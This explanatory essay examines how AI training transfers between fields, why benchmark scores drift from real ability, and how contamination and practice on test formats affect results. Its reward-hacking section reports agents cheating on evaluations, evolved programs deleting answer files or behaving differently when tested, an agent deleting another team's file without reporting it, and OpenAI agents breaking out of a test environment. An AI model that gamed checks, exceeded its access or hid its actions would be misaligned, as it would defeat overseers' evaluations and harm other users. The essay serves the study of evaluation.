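Broad training can't show which questions helped with which tasks. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 questions from a single field, and tested every copy in four fields. The logic questions were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

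| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Any kind of practice raised the maths score by roughly 20 points, but this pattern did not hold for logic or puzzles. The copy trained on logic ended at 97.7% on the logic test, while no other copy scored above 33%.

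The science gains may be partly a matter of answer format. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The copies started at between 8% and 11%, and the one trained on maths finished at 19.6%, still below chance. A model that scores 10% on such a test is probably failing to give its answers in the required form, and almost any practice at answering questions would partly fix that.

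Other measurements of the same base model support this explanation. Before any training, it scored 26.3% on the hardest part of GPQA in Ma and colleagues' test and 43.4% in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). On the same 500 maths problems, it started at about 40% in the table's experiment and 71.6% in Yin and colleagues'. From the higher starting scores in Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on maths added 8 points in maths and none on GPQA. A large gain from training can mean that the model learned a lot, or only that the researchers measured it badly at the start.

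Yin and colleagues found that training a model on maths questions with almost no programming in them raised its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Better formatting explains little of the gain in maths. The share of maths answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while the share with sound reasoning in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%.

They also trained a copy on ordinary chat requests. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored its responses without seeing any stored answers. This copy got 79.2% in maths and 82.3% on HumanEval, almost the same as the copy trained on maths problems. Most of the gain in maths and coding came within the first 1,000 questions.

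If training on chat requests works as well as training on maths problems, the model had probably already learned the relevant skills from the text it was first trained on, and either kind of later training made it use them more reliably. It probably didn't learn much maths from the problems.

Conversation was harder to improve by training on other tasks. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests, training on maths raised the score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on chat raised it to 61.2%. Adding more questions with fixed answers did not make up the difference. A checker that grades only the final answer does not reward tact or clear explanation, so training puts little pressure on the model to improve them.

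### New skills or old ones

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar split across six fields. They trained older Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 questions from each field. The models got better at maths, programming and science after practising other fields. They got meaningfully better at logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output only after practising that same skill. The team attributes the split to the models' earlier training, which included a great deal of maths, code and science and much less of the other three.

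If that is right, transfer is strongest where the model already knows most. These results therefore give little support to McKinstry's original plan. His networks would have read nothing before training on the test, so they would have had no hidden skills for the training to bring out.

The split between fields does not always hold, though. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same six kinds of task with smaller models. Practice with tables raised scores at predicting program output by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for practice with maths. Maths, the most popular training material, was among the least transferable fields. Training on an even mixture of all six fields beat training on any single field on every test, including that field's own. Because the mixture contained questions from every field, this result supports broad training but does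 not show transfer to a field the model had never practised.

The effect of training depends on the model as well as the questions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models got better at maths, but on many tasks outside maths, one improved and the other got worse.

To find out why, they compared 16 answers from the Qwen model before training with 16 from after it, for each of 240 questions. An AI model sorted the answers by strategy, such as an exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training had made some strategies more common and displaced others.

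This could explain why training on one kind of task sometimes improves performance on others and sometimes doesn't. If maths practice makes a model more likely to set up equations, the model will do better on physics problems but worse on a riddle that depends on noticing a pun. Which other tasks improve depends on the strategies they need and on the strategies the model favoured before training, which differ between companies' models.

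For 12.7% of the trained model's answers, the strategy did not appear in any of the 16 answers the model gave to the same question before training. One programming question asked for occurrences of one pattern that were close to occurrences of another. Before training, all 16 answers compared the positions pair by pair. Afterwards, 11 of the 16 used a binary search, which is much faster. This does not prove that the model learned something new, because a strategy it used once in a hundred attempts before training would usually be missing from a sample of 16.

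Allowing many more attempts gives a better idea of what a model could already do before training. On a planning task called BoxNet, Qwen solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts before the maths training and 51% after it. But in maths itself, and in most other cases, training helped models solve more problems on a single attempt but fewer in 1,024 attempts. They had become more reliable on familiar problems and lost some rare successes.

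More varied practice seems to help. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training a Llama model on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds improved its maths more than training it on 25,000 real contest problems did. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models got better at unfamiliar tasks with software tools as the number of practice environments grew from 50 to 75 to 85. The last step brought a smaller gain, as one would expect from adding 10 environments rather than 25, though the paper treats it as a sign of diminishing returns.

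### Evolving the software around a fixed model

All these experiments adjusted a model's weights. In *The Trinity*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the selection that McKinstry wanted, but they applied it to the software around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and did not change the model. This software, called a *harness*, controls what information the model gets, what it keeps in memory, how it plans and when it acts.

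The tasks in their 28 training benchmarks ranged from chess problems to a simulated robot. The team had AI agents work out which abilities the tasks required, such as keeping track of a changing situation or checking a guess against the evidence. For each combination of abilities, the system built simplified practice worlds, ran the model in them and used its successes and failures to revise the harness. Four rounds of this produced a family tree of specialised harnesses, in which later ones reused parts of earlier ones.

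Average scores rose by 34 points on the 28 training benchmarks, from 39.1 to 73.2, and by 26 points on 18 unseen ones. The unseen benchmarks included two real-world robot tasks, where success rose from 0% to 60%. Without those two, the gain on unseen benchmarks was 22 points.

The 26-point gain overstates how much carried over, because for each task the researchers counted only the result from the harness that worked best, which nobody could know in advance. When the system had to choose a harness itself, the gain on unseen benchmarks was 23.5 points.

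Before each final test, the model got five practice trials on the benchmark, even if it was an "unseen" one, and took notes on what it learned. With the original harness, the practice trials alone raised the unseen average by 11 points. A comparison without practice trials is the fairest measure of transfer, but the team published one for the first round only. In that comparison, new harness parts raised scores by 18 points on the training benchmarks and by 10 on the unseen ones.

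A gain of 10 points on new benchmarks is still considerable, but much of it depended on matching the right harness to each task. The evolved harnesses were specialized, much like the single-benchmark models in the Apple experiment. When the researchers picked one at random for each task after four rounds, the average score on unseen benchmarks was 46.2, slightly below the 48.7 that the original harness reached with the same practice trials.

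The experiment does not test McKinstry's main question, which is whether selection against a test would produce knowledge in the first place. Claude Opus 5's weights never changed, so it learned nothing lasting from the 28 benchmarks. A better harness can help it use the knowledge it already has, as a notebook and a checklist help a doctor. The experiment does show that a score can guide a search towards methods that work elsewhere, as long as a capable model applies them.

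### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has made the best-known case that models tuned to tests transfer poorly. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was puzzled that models did very well on hard evaluations while their effect on the economy lagged far behind. As an example, he said a model might fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

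Sutskever suspected that the developers were partly responsible. In pretraining they use nearly all the text they have, so they don't need to think hard about what to include. In reinforcement learning they have to choose the tasks, and he thought they based some of them on the evaluations they wanted their models to do well on at release.

To illustrate the consequences of training toward a test, Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models are like the first student, only more so. He thought the underlying problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

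The analogy is good, but it supports a narrower claim than it seems to. The second student was probably more talented from the start, since 100 hours were enough. The first student's other 9,900 hours made the contest result a poorer guide to talent, but nothing in the story suggests they made that student worse at anything. In the same way, an employer learns less about a model from a high score if its developer trained it for that kind of test, even if the training did some good elsewhere.

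In December 2025, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a stronger conclusion. Whole companies were building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or to make financial models in Excel. If AI were close to learning as people do, Patel argued, nobody would need to build in such skills one at a time. (Patel has since become far more optimistic about the pace of progress.)

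Some developers openly work the way Sutskever described. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that analyzes an agent's failures on a benchmark, identifies the skills the agent lacks and generates practice tasks for each. This raised the success rate by 15.3 points to 48.2% on a customer-service benchmark, and by 15 points to 41% on a software-engineering benchmark. Both gains were on the benchmarks used to choose the practice tasks. They could reflect broadly useful skills, such as finding the right customer record, but confirming that would require testing the agent on a different benchmark.

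When researchers have tested models on tasks beyond the ones they were trained for, they have found some of the failures Sutskever would expect. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models with impressive maths scores and found that only some carried their progress over to other fields. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents trained in a narrow set of fixed environments often fail when the rules change, for example when the same action needs a different command. The HellaSwag specialist that scored close to chance on MMLU also fits this pattern.

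The jump in programming after maths practice and the gains from the 39 unrelated benchmarks show most clearly that training toward a test can improve performance outside it. They don't refute Sutskever's claim, because he was comparing models with people, and none of these experiments gave people the same practice and measured how much of it carried over. A model could transfer a good deal of what it learns but still less than a person would.

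### Exam scores and paid work

Sutskever's puzzle was the gap between evaluations and useful work, and both now have figures. The best model in Phan and colleagues' original paper of January 2025 scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions with the faulty answer key. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

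The Remote Labor Index comes much closer to measuring job performance. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

So performance on paid work improved as exam scores rose. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Sutskever's puzzle, that rising scores came with almost no practical improvement. But with a success rate of 41%, most of the projects still fell below a professional's standard.

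These scores do not establish that training for exams made the models better at freelance work. Over these two years, developers also used more computation, improved pretraining, trained models to work through long tasks and gave them better tools, any of which could have raised both scores. Tools alone may account for part of the rise on the exam, since a model that can search the web or run a program has an advantage over one that must answer from memory.

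The comparison also has only a few data points for each measure, and almost any two measures of AI performance would have risen between early 2025 and late 2026. Developers may have trained for freelance-style projects too, so the second score could also reflect targeted training. To separate the causes, a developer could train two copies of one model with the same amount of computation, include exam questions in only one copy's training, and then test both on the same freelance projects.

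## How can the score rise without the ability it stands for?

A developer can raise an exam score without making the model better at the subject. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version in 1975. It concerned statistical relationships that broke down when officials relied on them to control the money supply.

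A score on a knowledge test can rise without the ability it stands for, even if nobody is dishonest, because the score also reflects whatever else affects the answers. A trainer who keeps the top-scoring programs selects for both. For example, a program that knows nothing about Napoleon might answer "Is Napoleon dead?" correctly by guessing yes. Its training data might include a web page that lists the question with its accepted answer, which researchers call *contamination*. It might have learned in training that the answer to questions about historical figures on this test is nearly always yes. Or it might have access to the computer that does the marking, and change the mark.

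McKinstry's main protection was the size of his test. A very large test makes a high score by luck unlikely, but it does little about leaked items, shortcuts or interference with the scoring.

### Luck

Suppose 10,000 programs would each get 70% of all possible items right, and a trainer tests them on 1,000 items. Their scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.85 standard deviations above the average, so the top program will score about 75.6%. It is no better than the others and will score about 70% on new items.

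On a million items, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.046 points and the winner would score about 70.2%. The number of programs matters much less than the number of items. With a million programs and only 1,000 items, the winner would score about 77%.

In practice some programs are better than others, so a high score is partly deserved. The psychologist Truman Kelley worked out in the 1920s how much of it to believe:

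expected ability = *m* + *r* × (score − *m*), where *r* = *V*ₐ / (*V*ₐ + *V*ₙ)

*m* is the average ability of the population, *V*ₐ is the variance of ability (its standard deviation squared) and *V*ₙ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the programs' true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. On 1,000 items, *r* is 4/(4 + 2.1), or 0.66, so a program that scores 76% has an expected accuracy of 73.9%. On a million items, *r* is above 0.999, so the trainer can use the score as the estimate without correcting it. If all the programs are equally good, *V*ₐ is zero and the estimate is 70% whatever the score.

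The formula assumes that ability and noise are independent and that both follow bell curves. It fails badly when a few programs get their marks by means other than ability. Suppose one of the 10,000 programs is of average ability but has the answer key. The best program without the key will score about 79.5% on the 1,000 items, with an expected accuracy of about 76%. The program with the key will score 100%. The formula puts its accuracy at about 90%, but its accuracy without the key is 70%. A trainer who breeds only from the winner will get no improvement in ability, and extending the test to a million items won't help if the key covers them too.

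### Leaked items

*Contamination*, the leaking of test material into training data, is often hard to spot. A developer can search for exact copies of test items and delete them, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that offers AI agents optional shortcuts, points out that this misses paraphrases and near-duplicates. A filter that removes "Are most cats furry?" would leave "Do the majority of cats have fur?" in place. Training and test items can also share a source. If a Mindpixel contributor typed ten statements about the same film, and nine went into training, the tenth would be an easy test item.

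Even the total score can reveal answers if a trainer uses the same items many times. Suppose a trainer knows nothing about a test of 1,000 yes/no items except the total score of each answer sheet she submits. She submits a sheet of random answers. If it scores below 50%, she reverses every answer, so it scores above 50%. Sheets made this way average about 51.3%. After 1,000 submissions, she answers each item with the majority vote of her sheets and scores about 79%. She would still score only about 50% on new items.

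On a million items, the same 1,000 submissions would get the trainer only to 51%, so a larger test helps here too. But the gain depends on the number of submissions relative to the number of items. A selection run with 1,000 candidates and 100,000 generations would produce 100 million test scores, enough in principle to extract nearly every answer. Selection uses the scores less efficiently than the trainer does, but it gets the same kind of information from them.

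The best-documented recent leak concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. In each, a model must resolve a real bug report or change request from a public software project, and the project's own tests check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 problems for faults, and it became a standard measure of progress. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

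One issue was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem didn't ask for.

The other was leakage, because the problems, the corrections and discussions of them had been on the web for years. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced the original correction or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification code.

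The two faults made each other worse. A programmer who has never seen the original correction can't guess an unstated function name, but a model that remembers the correction can supply it. Flawed problems therefore favour memory over ordinary competence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter introduced in a later version of the software, which helped it meet an unstated requirement.

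Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. This doesn't show that leaks caused the rise, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well, and OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from leaks overall. But the leaks were large enough that a gain of a few points was now little evidence of greater ability.

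OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit, in which an automated process with human review classified 27.4% of the problems as broken and a team of engineers classified 34.1% that way. The company withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

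Some of the broken problems were too easy to pass because their tests did not properly check the requested feature. The engineers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems. If the other problems they considered broken could not be passed fairly, a model could fairly score at most about 75%, but the best score was over 80%. Either some of those other problems could be passed fairly, or memory helped models pass them.

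Older programming benchmarks show the same pattern. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who sorted the problems in two such benchmarks by how similar they were to text that models had trained on. They found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the most and least similar problems. Part of the gap may be due to difficulty, since problems that appear all over the web are often simple.

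### Practising the kind of question

Working through old exam papers raises a student's mark by more than it improves her knowledge of the subject, though it isn't cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the equivalent in language models, which they call *training on the test task*. A developer might add question-and-answer material to the training text, or choose the text by its effect on benchmark scores, without leaking any test items.

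They took 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, none of which had received the final training that turns a model into a chatbot. They tested them on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models with more pretraining computation generally do better, so they separated its effect from that of a model's age by fitting this equation to the scores:

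*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. Below the threshold *c*, more computation doesn't help and the model only guesses. Above it, *α* is the rate at which accuracy rises. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computation. The cutoff is November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind around then, and moving it by a few months did not change the findings.

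The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra practice and tested them again. The practice was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

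To check this explanation, the researchers tried to create the lead. They gave practice to copies of the older models, which then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received the full practice, the leads fell to 0.6 points.

Researchers showed what the newer models had learned by changing the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The usual scoring method for these calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, so the model doesn't have to pick a letter from a list. Scored this way, newer and older models did about equally well. The researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with the four options listed as A to D.

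| Test, in A-to-D format | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The questions and answers were the same, so the newer models were better at choosing a letter but did not know more. Their lead also almost disappeared when the researchers scored MMLU without the list of options.

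The effect could change how families of models compared. Before the extra practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than two rival families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU. After equal practice, all three followed nearly the same trend. The apparent progress in the best score for a given amount of computation also shrank to about a sixth of its earlier size.

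The proposed correction is to give every model the same practice, and enough of it, before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Organisers did not ban the training, and anyone could do it.

The evidence is strongest for multiple choice, where changing the format shows that the lead did not come from knowledge. It is weaker for GSM8K, because six hundred thousand mathematics problems may teach some mathematics as well as the format. If they do, the newer models' 19-point lead could have been partly a real gap in skill, which the older models then closed.

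McKinstry's yes/no format has the same problem. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a language model in training became able to use facts in each of six question formats. The model could complete sentences with facts after about 70,000 training steps and handle multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could not reliably judge statements true or false until a late stage of training, after more than 868,000 steps. For most of that time, a trainer who watched only a yes/no test would have thought the model knew almost nothing. The score would then have jumped when the model learned to answer yes/no questions, even if it had acquired no new facts.

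A network trained on Mindpixel might also have learned shortcuts from the wording. People who write false statements tend to use words like "always" and "never", so a network could get many items right by answering no whenever one of those words appeared. It would do just as well on held-out items from the same contributors, because they wrote those items in the same way.

### Interference with the scoring

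A program that can act on its surroundings may be able to affect the scoring itself. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, though they also use the term more broadly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Selection can raise a program's score without improving the ability being tested, even when the program can't understand that it is being tested. In 2018, Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues published a collection of surprising results from simulated evolution. In one, a researcher was evolving programs that were scored by comparing their output with stored files of correct answers. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly broken. One had deleted the files, and the scorer gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

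In another case, Charles Ofria was evolving programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and discarded the fast ones. The population eventually sped up anyway. The programs had evolved not to copy when they received the test environment's inputs, but they still copied quickly everywhere else. Any variant that happened to be slow during the test and fast outside it left more descendants.

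Language models that work as agents have far more ways to interfere with a test, because they can run programs, search the web and read files, sometimes including the test's own files. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked each of the 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were excluded. Cheating multiplied some models' scores by as much as five.

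Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated on some of the tasks they passed, and four cheated more under some versions of the instructions than without them.

The worst known case occurred in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions the episode in reporting new measurements from Gray Swan, an AI security company.

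Those measurements appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so the rate can differ greatly between models from the same company.

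Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than interfering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. This was careless and possibly harmful, but the agent did not falsify a score. The cheating rates are also averages over only 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would get 4%. The rates are useful for comparing models on these scenarios, but they don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work.

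In an evolving population, a successful cheat spreads because the cheaters have more descendants. It can spread much faster among agents that can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, a third of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

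Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on new problems where they had no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen any earlier work. A trainer running McKinstry's scheme with such agents would therefore need to find a cheat before the other agents saw it.

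It is hard to tell when an agent has used a loophole, because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes, as Efroni points out. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but not for the ones nobody thought of.

### How well the defences work

The most obvious protection against leaks is to keep the test items secret, as Gray Swan does with its own tests. This works only if the items really are secret. In SWE-bench Verified, the models didn't see the tests while they worked, but the material those tests came from was already public.

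Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cast doubt on how much secrecy helps. They studied 60 benchmarks for *saturation*, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Their index compares the score of the top model, *s*₁, with that of the fifth, *s*₅:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

*SE* is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. When that difference is small compared with *SE*, *S* is close to 1. *S* was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Benchmarks with private test items were not statistically significantly less saturated than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone.

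That is good advice, but the comparison is very weak evidence for it. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a large difference. It also measured how saturated the benchmarks were, not how fast they saturated.

The index also can't distinguish high scores earned through ability from those gained by cheating. If five models have mastered a subject, they will all score near the top of a private test, and *S* will be high even though the items stayed secret. The study is therefore better evidence about how long a benchmark stays useful than about whether hidden items prevent cheating.

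Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, which seems to support McKinstry, though part of this result follows from their formula. To keep the biggest benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of items with its square root when calculating the noise. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%, *S* is 0.94 (very high saturation) with 1,000 items and 0.13 (low) with a million. A trainer does benefit from the larger test, because selection requires telling good candidates from slightly better ones. If the test can't separate them, the trainer is selecting by chance.

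New test items protect against leaks without relying on secrecy. Ganhotra points to LiveCodeBench, which records when each programming problem was published, so testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. Mindpixel's contributors submitted nearly 1,000 items a day in the first year, so once enough people had answered each month's new items, McKinstry could have tested a network on them before adding them to the training set. This would have caught memorisation but not a dependence on words like "always", because each month's contributors would have written in much the same way.

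Another defence limits what the trainer can learn from the score. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed one such algorithm, the Ladder, for public competitions where entrants submit repeatedly and see their results on a leaderboard. It compares each submission with the entrant's best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best again.

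This defeats the trainer with her random answer sheets. On 1,000 items, nearly all of her sheets score within five points of 50%, so with a five-point margin she almost never sees a change and doesn't know which sheets to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score grows extremely slowly, as the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attack like hers makes the error grow roughly as the square root of the number of submissions.

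But a fitness test cannot use the Ladder, because selection relies on differences as small as one item in a million, and the Ladder hides them. A trainer has to accept full feedback on the training items and can use the Ladder only to protect a separate held-out set.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed correcting for training on the test task by giving all models equal practice. This requires access to the models' weights, or at least a way to train them further, and outsiders often have neither for the leading commercial models. Published comparisons are usually much less equal. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined the scores that four companies announced in the same week for one programming benchmark. The scores, from 67.4% to 75.4%, looked like a ranking, but the companies had run their models with different software and copied some figures from one another.

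None of these measures stops an agent from interfering with the scoring. To guard against that, the tester has to keep the marking out of the agent's reach and check how the agent got its answers. Ganhotra asks for every leaderboard score to come with a public record that includes audit results, checks for leaks and a second score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner. OpenAI published the conclusions of its two audits but did not say which problems it considered broken, so other developers cannot calculate that second score.

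### When rankings survive

The field has relied on benchmarks for decades and has made a great deal of progress, despite their many faults. Hardt (2025), who worked on both the Ladder and the study of practice, tries to explain this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he accepts the usual criticisms, including Goodhart's law. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test set away and used it sparingly, but they put it on the internet and tested on it constantly.

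Hardt's main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which a neural network beat all other methods in 2012. Researchers competed on it for most of a decade. Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the later checks in an essay that shares its title with his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. When researchers tested the same models on other collections of pictures, the scores often changed a lot, but the models that did better on ImageNet usually still did better.

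The most demanding check used ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. Its makers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's ranking of models carries over to other settings but the scores do not.

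A ranking can survive a bad test because many faults affect every model about equally. If the marking is too strict, for example, everyone's score falls. Marie's figures include a small illustration. On a benchmark called AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta tested the same two models under different conditions and reported 50.3% and 46.7%. The scores roughly doubled, but Opus 5 was ahead both times. (With only two models, this would happen half the time by chance.)

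Hardt's argument is more favourable to McKinstry than it first appears. A trainer who keeps the better half of a population needs to know only which candidates are better, so inflated scores do no harm if all the scores are inflated equally.

Faults in a test of language models often affect some models much more than others. Entrants in the ImageNet contest could all train on the same pictures, but developers of language models choose their own training text and rarely disclose it, so one model may have had much more practice for the test than another. Hardt says this threatens the rankings themselves, and recommends giving the models equal practice. Cheating affects models even less evenly. If it multiplies one model's score by five and leaves another's alone, the ranking can easily change.

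Combining many tests into one ranking adds another problem. Hardt compares it to an election in which each test is a voter. Every voting system can produce odd results, and he notes that adding a few weak models to a popular set of benchmarks can change the order of the strongest ones. The more varied the tests, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to such irrelevant changes. McKinstry avoided this problem by adding up the answers to individual items, so one candidate's total doesn't depend on who else takes the test.

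But McKinstry's candidates would have competed on the same items that shaped them. The ImageNet networks were trained on one set of pictures and ranked on another. Their designers often looked at the second set, but the networks never trained on it. Selecting candidates by their total on the training items favours those that have absorbed the most accidental detail about those items. McKinstry planned to hold back a tenth of the collection, which could have given him a more trustworthy ranking as long as he didn't use it to choose the parents of each new generation.

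## Could a system answer every question and understand nothing?

In a July 2001 message, Brian Atkins dismissed even a network that correctly answered questions it had not been trained on as at most "some kind of advanced search engine". Atkins compared it to a network that recognises particular words in speech without knowing what the speaker means.

Bradbury had raised a different doubt two days earlier. He wrote that humans needed their whole evolutionary history to become conscious. Modern people can't chip flint or stalk a mammoth, so their answers might not hold enough of that history to produce consciousness again. McKinstry could end up with a machine that passed the Turing test but wasn't conscious.

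Atkins was asking about understanding, and Bradbury was asking whether the machine would experience anything. A newborn who feels hunger is conscious but understands no arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about whether something could understand arithmetic and feel nothing, but researchers can learn a good deal about what a machine understands without settling that question.

McKinstry replied to Bradbury that he considered consciousness "a communication issue", and that it would be a double standard to deny it to a machine that passed the Turing test. His argument has some force, since nobody can observe another person's experience, and people accept one another as conscious because of what they say and do. But people also have evidence besides behaviour, because each of us knows that we are conscious and that other people have the same kind of brain and ancestry as we do. A machine trained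 on human answers has neither. Its answers would also be poor evidence either way, because the answer key rewards it for answering as people do, so it would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

### A machine that looks everything up

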